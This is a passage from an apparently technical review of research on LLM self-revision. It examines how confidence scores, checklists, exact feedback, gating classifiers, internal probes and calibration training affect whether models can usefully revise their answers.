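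The corrupted diagnoses show the risk of relying on explanations. They reduced accuracy by 1.5 points for one model and 1.3 for the other, compared with no feedback. A model's own list of doubts could easily contain similar mistakes, as when the agent thought its pen might be a pencil. A wrong explanation can lead the model to change a particular step that was correct, whereas a wrong confidence score only makes it too doubtful or too confident.

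Feedback from a model of the same ability can still help somewhat. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with feedback written by an unchanged copy of itself. It then averaged 65.6% without feedback at test time, compared with 61.2% after GRPO and 68.4% after training with GPT-4o's feedback. During that training, though, a program checked the answers, and the copy gave feedback only when every attempt had failed, so the model had to explain its errors but not detect them.

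### Knowing what to fix

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate finding a fault from repairing it. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Models gave an initial answer and could then revise it up to four times.

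Even the strongest of the 34 models barely improved when revising without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the feedback listed the requirements the previous answer had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7% and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.

Two models also had a condition in between, in which they saw the full checklist but received no instructions on how to improve.

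| Model | First answer | No help | Full checklist | Missed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

With the checklist alone, both models gained about two-thirds as much as they did when the feedback identified the missed requirements. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often make a correction but have trouble finding what needs correcting. When the researchers gave feedback on only half of the checklist, models fixed most of those items but made much less progress on the rest.

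However, a checklist item could reveal part of the expected content as well as point to faults, because Lee and colleagues produced most of the checklists from reference answers. Models also wrote their first answers without seeing the checklist, and one of the Self-Refine tasks had the same problem. Giving models the checklist at the start would show how much of the improvement comes from revision.

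The results therefore put a high upper limit on how much structured feedback can help, but a model's own doubts will usually help much less, because a model that could identify the requirements it missed would often have met them in its first answer. Its doubts are most useful when it can identify a gap it didn't fill at first, such as an unchecked calculation or a source it hasn't consulted.

Model size also matters. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 30.1% even when told at each turn which requirements it had missed. This fits Igitkhanian and Arakelyan's finding that small models gained little from hints based on the correct answer.

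### Complete and correct feedback

A better explanation can't help a model that can't carry out the correction. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed errors from the feedback by using tasks that a program can check exactly. Some tasks required a text with a certain number of words and certain phrases. Others required particular words in particular positions, or combined a sentence count with forbidden words or limits on sentence length.

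After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation. For a text of the wrong length, it gave the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. Models could revise up to eight times, and the run ended when a draft met all the requirements.

Average success across the three groups of tasks ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The strongest recent models can therefore act on this kind of feedback almost every time, but the average across all 19 models was only 55.5%. Larger models did not always do better. On the length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with only 30.0% for the much larger Qwen3 32B.

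When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen, Llama succeeded on 84.6% and Qwen on 15.8%. Both received feedback from the same program, so the gap came from how they edited the text rather than from poor first drafts.

Jiang and colleagues tested single edits by holding a text fixed and varying the number of words the model had to add or remove. Some models made changes that were too small, and some handled additions and deletions differently. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, typically left the word count unchanged for requests ranging from removing ten words to adding twenty, even though each request clearly stated the exact number of words and whether to add or remove them.

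Models are unlikely to fail these tasks by sticking to an answer they are confident in, since a word count isn't a matter of opinion. The tasks also require no specialist knowledge. The failures suggest that making a precise edit is a separate skill, which a model doesn't gain from a better confidence estimate or a clearer explanation. The accuracy of the stated doubts matters more for models that have this skill.

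When models failed, they had often repeated themselves. In 84.8% of the failed length runs, at least one draft was identical to an earlier one. The standard household agent also repeated itself, moving its bowl on and off the desk.

When a system stores a model's past attempts and doubts, the stored text may encourage the model to repeat itself. Jiang and colleagues took runs in which a model had repeated itself and removed the earlier drafts and feedback, keeping only the current draft and its report. Llama 3.1 8B then produced a new draft on the next attempt 42 percentage points more often, and GLM-4 9B did so 49 points more often. But the final success rate rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and by 5 points for GLM, to 8.3%.

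With other models and tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition more common. So whether an agent should keep a record of its doubts may depend on the model and task. The Salesforce tests showed a small benefit from keeping one, but they didn't measure whether old doubts kept agents from trying something new.

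## Using confidence to decide whether to revise at all

A gate is a program that compares each answer's confidence score with a threshold and sends only the answers below it for revision, so the model never has to see or interpret the score.

### Which answers are worth revising

The break-even accuracy can also serve as a rule for single answers. If the recovery rate r and the harm rate h are the same at every level of confidence, revising an answer helps on average when its probability p of being correct is below the break-even value:

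p < r / (r + h)

For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, this threshold is about 87%. Revising a hundred answers that each have an 80% chance of being right would gain two or three correct answers, while revising a hundred with a 95% chance would lose three or four. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates on Humanity's Last Exam give a threshold of only 14%, so on that test the model should keep many answers that are probably wrong.

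The threshold falls if mistakes introduced by revision are especially harmful or if computation is expensive. If a harmful flip counts w times as much as a recovery, and the computation for each revision offsets c recoveries, the condition becomes p < (r − c) / (r + w × h). Counting harmful flips double and ignoring computation (w = 2, c = 0) lowers Llama-3.1-70B's threshold from 87% to 76%. Zhang includes both adjustments in the theory, but the experiments count recoveries and harmful flips equally and ignore computation.

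The rule requires a calibrated probability, so an uncalibrated score needs a threshold chosen on labelled questions instead.

### Doubtful answers the model cannot fix

In practice, the two rates vary with confidence. A model's confidence in an answer is often low because the question is hard for it, and in those cases its second attempt is also likely to be wrong.

In the extreme case, revision amounts to answering again from scratch. On a hard question that the model gets right 20% of the time, the recovery rate is then 20% and the harm rate is 80%. On an easy question that it gets right 90% of the time, the rates are 90% and 10%. In both cases the break-even accuracy equals the chance that the first answer was right, so revision gains nothing on average, even if the confidence score matches that chance exactly.

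A developer who measured only average rates would miss this. With equal numbers of hard and easy questions, the average recovery rate is 27.8%, the average harm rate is 22.7% and the threshold is 55%. The developer would therefore send every hard question for revision and expect a gain of 18 percentage points on them, when the actual gain would be zero.

A better rule is to revise when the answer is more likely to be right after revision than before. This requires predicting whether the second answer will be right, as well as the first. Revision helped on the 13 GSM8K questions that GPT-3.5 answered inconsistently, but low confidence doesn't guarantee that revision will help. When other speakers press a model to change its answer, its confidence only weakly predicts whether it will switch from a right answer to a wrong one. A model's activations may be a better predictor than its confidence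 of which errors it can fix.

### What a gate has to beat

A gate is useful only if it beats both never revising and always revising. Chen and colleagues give a formula for its gain over the initial answers:

gain = (1 − a) × S_wrong × r − a × S_right × h

Here a is the initial accuracy, S_wrong is the share of wrong answers that the gate selects for revision, and S_right is the share of right answers it selects. The rates r and h apply to the selected answers. If they are the same for all answers, a model that revises everything makes λ = (a × h) / ((1 − a) × r) harmful flips per recovery. The gate then beats never revising if S_wrong / S_right is greater than λ, and it beats always revising if (1 − S_wrong) / (1 − S_right) is less than λ.

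For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, revision breaks 159 right answers and fixes 122 wrong ones, so λ is 159/122, or 1.3. Revising everything loses 1.1 points, but a gate that selects 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones for revision would gain 0.8. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, λ is 44/381, or 0.12. Nearly any gate beats the initial answers, but to beat revising everything, a gate must exempt right answers almost nine times as often as wrong ones.

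Confidence that ranks answers well may still produce a negligible gain. Chen and colleagues simulated a task with an initial accuracy of 74%, a recovery rate of 28% and a harm rate of 96%. With an AUROC of 0.80, the best possible threshold gained only 0.26 points.

A third comparison, the counterpart of the shuffled score, is a gate that selects the same number of answers at random.

### Gates in the 29-model audit

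Zhang's gates use only information available after the initial answer. The features include measures of confidence, such as the average and lowest token probabilities and the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They also include whether the program could read the final answer, how long the response was, whether it was cut off, and whether the answer the model wrote matches the one to which it gives the highest probability.

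Zhang trained a gate by running the revision step on labelled questions and recording which revisions helped and which did harm. Zhang then trained a small classifier, either logistic regression or a set of decision trees, to predict these outcomes. The newest version of the code chooses the threshold on the training questions and applies it unchanged to the test questions. Because the classifier predicts the effect of revision directly, it can in principle learn to identify doubtful answers that revision would not fix.

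The results range from a clear success to a complete failure.

| Model | Test | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate allowed 276 recoveries and 106 harmful flips. Revising everything lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, a net loss of about 278 answers. It would also have made those 276 recoveries, so it must have broken at least 554 correct answers. The gate therefore blocked at least 448 harmful flips, provided the two sets of figures describe the same run.

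For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the improvement comes from revision itself. Revising every answer corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 correct ones wrong. The confidence gate kept 369 of those corrections and prevented 20 of those errors, for a net gain of eight correct answers over revising everything.

With Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the gate missed a 27.6-point gain that came from revising every answer. A gate can match that result by selecting every answer, so the problem was in its training or threshold rather than in the revisions.

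Across all the models, 29 of the 78 gate results in Zhang's tables beat both alternatives. Nineteen of these were on BoolQ, where revision usually does harm, and five were on each of the other tests. Only nine of the 78 beat the better alternative by a full percentage point. A gate can also save computation. On BoolQ, the policy chosen for each model avoided a median of 56.5% of the tokens needed to revise every answer.

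It is unclear how much of the success comes from confidence. Zhang also tried simple gates that used only one type of feature. On BoolQ, gates based on confidence beat both alternatives in 10 of 17 runs, and gates based on answer format did so in 15 of 23. The median gain over the initial answers was 0.4 points for both. On Corr2Cause, confidence gates beat both alternatives in 1 of 15 runs and format gates in 5 of 19. These results suggest that some gates work partly by finding answers the program couldn't read, though the comparison isn't controlled because the sets of models differed.

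Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. Zhang could not match the saved settings to every result, and so cannot confirm that the gates were chosen without using the test questions. Some recorded figures are also inconsistent. For instance, three gates are recorded as revising every answer but did not score the same as unconditional revision.

### Weak signals in small models, little to gain in larger ones

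To avoid choosing a threshold on the test questions, Chen and colleagues split each question set in half, chose the threshold on one half, and kept the labels for the other half encrypted until the threshold was final. They again looked separately at questions with two readable answers.

The smallest models tested, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed many readable answers, so a good gate could have prevented a lot of harm. But on MMLU, the 0.8-billion-parameter model's best confidence signal was too weak, with an AUROC of 0.517 when a one-point gain would have required 0.779. On multiple-choice science questions, the 2-billion-parameter model had a respectable AUROC of 0.788, but revision fixed so few errors that no signal could have produced a one-point gain.

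In models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, by contrast, confidence was sometimes informative, but the models rarely changed a readable answer, so a gate could make little difference. Even a perfect gate would have gained at most about 3.6 points over the better of never revising and always revising, and usually much less.

Only Qwen3.5-9B on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, had both a good enough signal and some room for improvement. With a signal and threshold fixed in advance, the gate beat the better alternative by 0.5 points, or one question out of 200. It did not significantly outperform a random gate that revised the same number of answers.

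The revision prompt was mild, so a gate might have more to work with if the second attempt were more ambitious.

### CoRefine

After each attempt at a mathematics problem, *CoRefine* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) uses a reasoning model's confidence to decide whether to stop, re-examine the same approach or try a different one. It uses the confidence of the entire reasoning trace, not just the final answer.

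For each token, the program takes the 20 most likely options and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. A higher value means more confidence, because when one option has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. With only two options, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would give 2.31.

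The program divides the trace into 16 segments and averages the confidence in each. The controller, a neural network with about 211,000 parameters, uses the 16 averages to pick an action. Jin and colleagues trained it on past attempts. The right action was to stop if the attempt was correct, and otherwise depended on whether the same approach or a different one later succeeded. When no attempt followed a wrong one, they guessed the best action from the shape of the confidence curve.

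Using the whole trace matters because confidence started out slightly higher in wrong attempts than in correct ones. The table shows confidence in the first and last 30% of the reasoning, averaged over about 20,000 attempts.

| Model | Early, correct | Early, wrong | Late, correct | Late, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 16.61 | 16.66 | 17.00 | 15.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.86 | 18.31 | 17.01 | 15.81 |

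The early difference is tiny for DeepSeek-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and clearer for Qwen3-32B. The late difference is much larger and in the opposite direction. A gate that used only early confidence would therefore barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or even favour the wrong ones.

CoRefine does more than decide whether to revise. If the controller doesn't stop, the next prompt includes summaries of earlier attempts, instructions for the chosen action and statistics about the model's confidence. Any gain could come from these additions as well as from the decision to continue.

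Jin and colleagues tested CoRefine on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. They compared it with a majority vote among 20 independent attempts and with DeepConf, which discards low-confidence attempts before voting. The table shows average accuracy across the competitions and CoRefine's token use as a share of the majority vote's. PaCoRe-8B is a reasoning model with extra training to improve its calibration.

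| Model | One attempt | Majority of 20 | DeepConf, 20 attempts | CoRefine | CoRefine's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 74.4% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 16% |
| PaCoRe-8B | 72.7% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 85.2% | 60% |

CoRefine was about as accurate as the majority vote and used far fewer tokens. It was slightly less accurate than DeepConf, which also uses confidence but never revises.

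The advertised saving is much larger, at about 190-fold. It comes from dividing the 512 attempts in a majority vote by CoRefine's average of about 2.7 steps. Measured in tokens, the saving over that vote ranged from 62-fold to 286-fold for the first two models. But a vote among 512 is a wasteful baseline. For DeepSeek-8B, its accuracy was 82.2%, lower than that of the vote among 20. Using fewer tokens also doesn't always save time, because CoRefine makes its attempts one after another. With Qwen3-32B, CoRefine took over a third longer than the vote among 20 on two of the four competitions.

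The gain of 10 to 13 points over a single attempt combines extra computation, a new prompt and the controller's choices. To isolate the controller, an experiment would keep the prompts and the number of steps the same but choose at random which problems get more attempts. Jin and colleagues do not report one. Their results give better evidence that confidence can save computation. With limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20 attempts, CoRefine used an average of 1.4, 1.9, 2.5 and 4.8, and matched or beat a majority vote that used the full number. (The last figure is well above the headline average of 2.7, although the main experiments also allowed 20.)

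The controller seems to distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. In validation, the one for DeepSeek-8B stopped on 96.5% of correct attempts, and its reported precision implies it also stopped on about 37% of wrong ones. For Qwen3-32B, these figures were 85% and 15%. But the researchers appear to have split the data by attempt rather than by problem, so the controller may have trained on other attempts at the validation problems. The main results also cover all 30 problems in each competition, including some whose attempts were used to train the controller.

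Jin and colleagues also highlight a result from a version that explores several attempts in parallel. When the controller mostly voted to stop, which happened on 94 of 120 problems, 92.6% of the answers were correct. That version was right about 88% of the time overall, so a vote to stop was only modestly informative.

A threshold can fail when confidence changes between attempts, as happened during development. Average confidence fell from 15.65 on the first attempt to 12.94 on the second and to between 8 and 9 after that. A controller trained on a mixture of attempts therefore treated every first attempt as unusually confident and always stopped there. Adjusting the scores for the attempt number made it revise some answers, but did not reliably improve accuracy.

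Confidence can also reflect something other than correctness. When Jin and colleagues added the option "Insufficient information" to biology questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 38.5% to 3.4%. The models were more confident when they declined to answer than when they answered correctly, so a simple confidence threshold didn't help. CoRefine raised accuracy to 16.3%, but the gain could be due entirely to its revision prompts, which removed the extra option and required an answer.

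### Interrupting the reasoning

A gate that waits for a complete answer may let the model spend thousands of tokens on a mistaken idea. Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, monitor confidence while the model is still reasoning. Their measure is similar to CoRefine's, averaged over a sliding window of recent tokens. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, so it would give higher values for less certain predictions, but this is probably a typing error.)

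The method generates some complete attempts at the problem and records the lowest confidence in each. The threshold is the 10th percentile of these values. If the model's confidence falls below the threshold during a later attempt, the program pauses the model and sends it the problem, its partial reasoning and a request to find and correct any errors. The program adds the correction to the reasoning, and the model continues.

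In one example, the model got stuck on whether a grid could contain uncoloured rows. After the interruption, it reread the rule, concluded that every row and column needed a colour, and then counted the possible colourings.

Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). All four methods in the table use 32 attempts and a vote. "Restart" uses the same confidence trigger as reflection, but deletes the last sentence and lets the model continue.

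| Method | Problems solved | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 21 | 70.0% | 16.7 |
| Stop low-confidence attempts (DeepConf) | 22 | 73.3% | 15.6 |
| Restart | 23 | 76.7% | 16.5 |
| Reflection | 25 | 83.3% | 18.0 |

Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain. Reflection used only 8% more tokens than the majority vote, whereas increasing the vote from 2 to 32 attempts used about 19 times as many and raised accuracy by only 6.7 points.

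Restart and reflection share the same trigger, so the difference between them shows the effect of the reflection prompt, not the value of using confidence as the trigger. To measure that value, the researchers would have had to send the same prompt at random moments, which they did not do. A request to look for errors might help just as much at any point in the reasoning.

Reflection led to a correct answer in 65.8% of interrupted attempts, compared with 35.4% for restarting. We can't calculate how many attempts succeeded because of the interruption without knowing how many would have succeeded if left alone. The sample is also small. Reflection solved only two more problems than restarting and four more than the majority vote.

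### Training the model to stop or refine

CoRefine and Reflective Confidence leave the language model unchanged and use a separate program to decide whether to revise. In *ReVISE*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) train the model to make this decision itself. After each answer, the model produces either a marker that ends the response or one that begins a revision. The probability of the ending marker serves as the model's confidence in the answer.

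The training has two stages and uses preference pairs, which show the model a better and a worse continuation. The first stage trains the model to stop after a correct answer and revise after a wrong one. The second also trains it on what to write when it revises, using examples in which the reference solution follows a wrong answer.

In one test problem, carrots cost $120 and rose in price by 5% of the original price each year for three years. The model first added only two increases and answered 132. It then chose to revise, added the third increase and correctly answered 138.

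The table compares the accuracy of ReVISE and two simpler training methods. One trains the model only on the reference solutions, and the other also trains it on correct solutions it wrote. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Test | Reference solutions | With the model's own solutions | ReVISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 22.1% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
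| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 27.8% | 30.8% | 33.6% |

The models are weak by current standards, and the gains over the better alternative are 0.8 to 2.8 points. Unlike the other methods, ReVISE also makes a second attempt whenever it revises, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

Lee and colleagues partly tested this by changing what happened when the model triggered a revision. One version kept the first answer, and another answered the question afresh. ReVISE beat both, so revising its reasoning helped more than making another attempt. However, the fresh answers used random sampling, while ReVISE always picked the most likely token. Sampling can lower a small model's accuracy, so the comparison probably favours ReVISE.

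Both versions with a second attempt used the same decision about when to revise, so this test doesn't measure how good that decision was. The model's confidence ranked its answers reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.76 on GSM8K. But Lee and colleagues did not compare using confidence to choose which answers to revise with choosing them at random or revising every answer.

They did measure the value of confidence separately, in a vote among eight answers that used the same amount of computation with and without confidence. A plain majority vote on GSM8K was right 33.2% of the time. Weighting each answer by the model's confidence raised this to 33.9%, or about nine more correct answers out of 1,319. Weighting by the probability of the answer's own tokens lowered it to 32.7%.

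## What the model registers internally but does not report

Verbalised confidence is the easiest score to put in a revision prompt, but sometimes it contains almost no information about whether the answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying which answer a teenager had written. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o the correlation was negative, so they tended to be more confident when wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 88%.

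A model may still compute information that is more useful than what it states. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an outcome from the model's activations (the internal numbers it produces while processing text).

### Answering, verifying and answering again

The most detailed search of this kind is *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, in which Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model, 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The experiment had three steps:

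1. The model gave a short answer without reasoning and rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases.
2. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer, and responded Y or N to whether the answer was correct.
3. A third prompt repeated the question, the answer and the Y or N, and asked what the model believed the correct answer was.

The model therefore received its own verdict, not its confidence rating. It always wrote the most likely token, so any changes in its answers did not come from random sampling.

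Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The researchers don't list the flips, but their significance test depends only on the numbers of recoveries (wrong answers corrected) and harmful flips (correct answers made wrong). Together with the net gain, the test result implies about 310 recoveries and 40 harmful flips. That is a recovery rate of about 17% and a harm rate below 1%, which puts the break-even accuracy at about 96%.

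The model endorsed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed. The endorsed answers still made up nearly two-fifths of the wrong answers it changed, because there were so many of them. Roughly a third of these changes corrected the answer, whether the model had flagged or endorsed it.

The experiment had no control that asked the question again without verification, so the 3.7-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of verification. The first prompt also prohibited reasoning, while the last allowed it, and the final responses often included some. This reasoning could explain part of the gain, especially where the model endorsed an answer and then corrected it.

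### First-order and second-order confidence

The researchers interpret these results using a distinction from neuroscience. First-order confidence comes from the same signal that produced the answer, which in a language model is the token probability. If a model gives Monroe a probability of 0.4 and Jefferson 0.35, it answers Monroe, and the same probabilities still favour Monroe afterwards.

Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer, and that evaluation could favour Jefferson. Similarly, people who can't recall a name can still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

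A purely first-order system can detect some of its own errors, since a well-calibrated probability of 0.4 already means that the answer is probably wrong. The researchers' argument that it can't detect them is therefore too strong. But no other answer can score higher on such a signal than the one the system chose.

Among wrong answers, token probability barely predicted which ones the model would endorse (Y or N), while its stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC above 0.7. If the model had only first-order confidence, its stated confidence would add nothing to token probability as a predictor.

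The model had largely formed its verdict before it was asked to verify its answer. At the line break immediately after the answer, it had processed the question and answer but not the request to verify them, because it processes text from left to right. Probes trained on the activations there predicted the later Y or N verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of token probability, stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. Among wrong answers, the figures were 0.958 and 0.715.

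However, these figures concern the model's verdict on its answer, which was often wrong. The internal signal, as scored by the probe, correlated much more strongly with the strength of the verdict (0.91) than with whether the answer was correct (0.46). Stated confidence was also no better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76).

### Predicting which errors the model can fix

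Revision helps only if the model also finds a better answer. The researchers tried to predict which of the 856 wrong answers that the model changed would become correct. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.524, where 0.5 is chance, and the strength of the verdict had 0.531. Combining both with token probability gave 0.475. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.614.

That is better than chance but modest. Suppose a third of the changes succeed and the probe's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. About 41% of the higher-scoring half of the changes would then succeed, compared with 26% of the lower-scoring half. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer reached 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was correct, though the researchers don't specify whether they tested it on the same 856 cases.

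Even predicting these successes perfectly would not have raised accuracy here, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Such predictions could save computation, or let a system send the errors the model can't fix to a search engine.

The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe reached 0.679 and the model's outputs 0.575. The probe did much better, at 0.862, on a task where the model only had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But the probes did not transfer between tasks. One trained on trivia scored 0.547 on the sentence task, and one trained on the sentence task scored 0.477 on trivia. A developer would therefore need labelled examples of successful and failed revisions for each new task.

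In another version, Gemma judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o. It endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers from the same set of questions. The gap may reflect difficulty rather than a bias toward its own answers, since a model's own errors occur on questions that are hard for it. After rejecting GPT-4o's answers, Gemma usually gave the correct one, and probes predicted its successes with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly at first, so the probes may largely have detected whether it could already answer the question.

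### Damaging and restoring the signal

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the signal after the answer, the researchers replaced its internal representation of the answer with an average from other questions. They measured error detection with d′, which is zero when a model endorses right and wrong answers equally often. Across 1,000 questions, the replacement reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09.

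They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer while leaving the rest damaged. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the lost ability. Restoring some later positions had no effect, although probes could also predict the verdict from them.

In the reverse test, however, removing the information at the line break from an otherwise intact model hardly changed error detection. Removing it from both the line break and the last word of the answer impaired detection more than removing it from the last word alone. The model seems to store the evaluation in both places, so the line break is sufficient for much of its error detection but not necessary.

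This intervention concerned the Y or N verdict. It did not test whether the signal helps the model produce a better answer.

### Whether confidence changes what a model does

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a four-part experiment on when models decline to answer. In the first part, models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, and the researchers recorded their token-probability and verbalised confidence. In the second, the researchers added a fifth option to the same questions, which let the models decline to answer.

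GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. When its token-probability confidence from the first part of the study was 10 points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to decline. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty or the other factors the researchers tested. But GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well. Declining more than half the questions raised its accuracy on those it answered to only 69.1%, from 63.7% when it answered everything.

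The third part used activation steering to change confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers averaged the model's activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference while the model processed 500 new questions. The model declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% in the low-confidence condition to 53.7% in the high-confidence one.

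The researchers attribute about 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence. But they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the steering partly pushed the model towards or away from declining. The 67% figure has the same weakness, because the measure of changed confidence also included the probability of declining.

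The last part resembles the If-or-Else prompt. The model had to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction literally. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of about 46%, rather than 80%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

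These results make it more plausible that a model can follow an instruction to keep only the answers it is confident in. Declining to answer is easier than revising, though, because the model doesn't have to find a better answer.

### Willingness to stand by an answer

In all four models, verbalised confidence helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. But it was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026) investigated why in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Kumaran also led the previous two experiments, so much of this evidence comes from one research group.

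Eight models first answered questions and rated their confidence, in prompts that did not mention declining. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well confidence predicted this choice with how well it predicted correctness.

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted the choice better by an average of 0.16 AUROC. The average difference for token probability was only 0.015 in the models that did not reason before answering.

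A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model declines to answer whenever its estimate falls below some cutoff, the estimate will predict its choices perfectly, but it will predict correctness only as well as the estimate is accurate.

To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted whether a model would commit to an answer or decline (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was correct (median 0.49). So part of stated confidence reflects willingness to stand by an answer independently of the evidence for it.

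This conclusion assumes that token probability captures most of the model's internal information about whether its answer is correct. The assumption is weaker for reasoning models, whose stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed a similar split. Just after the answer, before the model knew it could decline, a probe predicted whether it would later do so with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. Steering along the part of the confidence direction not shared with token probability made the model decline either more or less often.

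This suggests that feeding a high stated confidence back into revision may mostly repeat the model's existing inclination to keep its answer. The verification experiment fits this interpretation, since stated confidence somewhat predicted whether the model would change a wrong answer but barely predicted whether the change would succeed. A direct test would compare feeding back stated confidence with feeding back a probe's estimate of whether the answer is correct.

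### Training a more accurate report

Training can make stated confidence much more accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that states its confidence p, from 0 to 1. The reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one.

If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is:

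q × (2p − p²) − (1 − q) × p² = 2pq − p²

The model's expected score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, stating 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27.

Training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The model had also learned to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.166. Stating about 0.36 every time could also have achieved good calibration at this low accuracy, but would have given a worse Brier score of about 0.23.

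Accuracy barely moved, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model's knowledge of its errors had improved far more than its ability to avoid them.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed uncertain. Average accuracy across six sets of factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a final answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. If the unfinished responses all counted as wrong, accuracy among the finished ones was about 30% before training and 29% after, so the whole gain could come from finishing more answers.

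Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a model to state the confidence score that a probe had computed from its activations. For example, Qwen3-14B named York instead of Glasgow as the UK's first European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of 85. The probe gave York a score of 66, so the researchers replaced 85 with 66 in the training text and left the wrong answer unchanged.

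After the model was trained on 10,000 such responses to TriviaQA questions, its expected calibration error on three other question sets fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Accuracy on these sets rose from 25.8% to 27.9%, but it rose to 28.1% when the model was trained on the same responses with their original confidence numbers, so better calibration did not cause the gain in accuracy.

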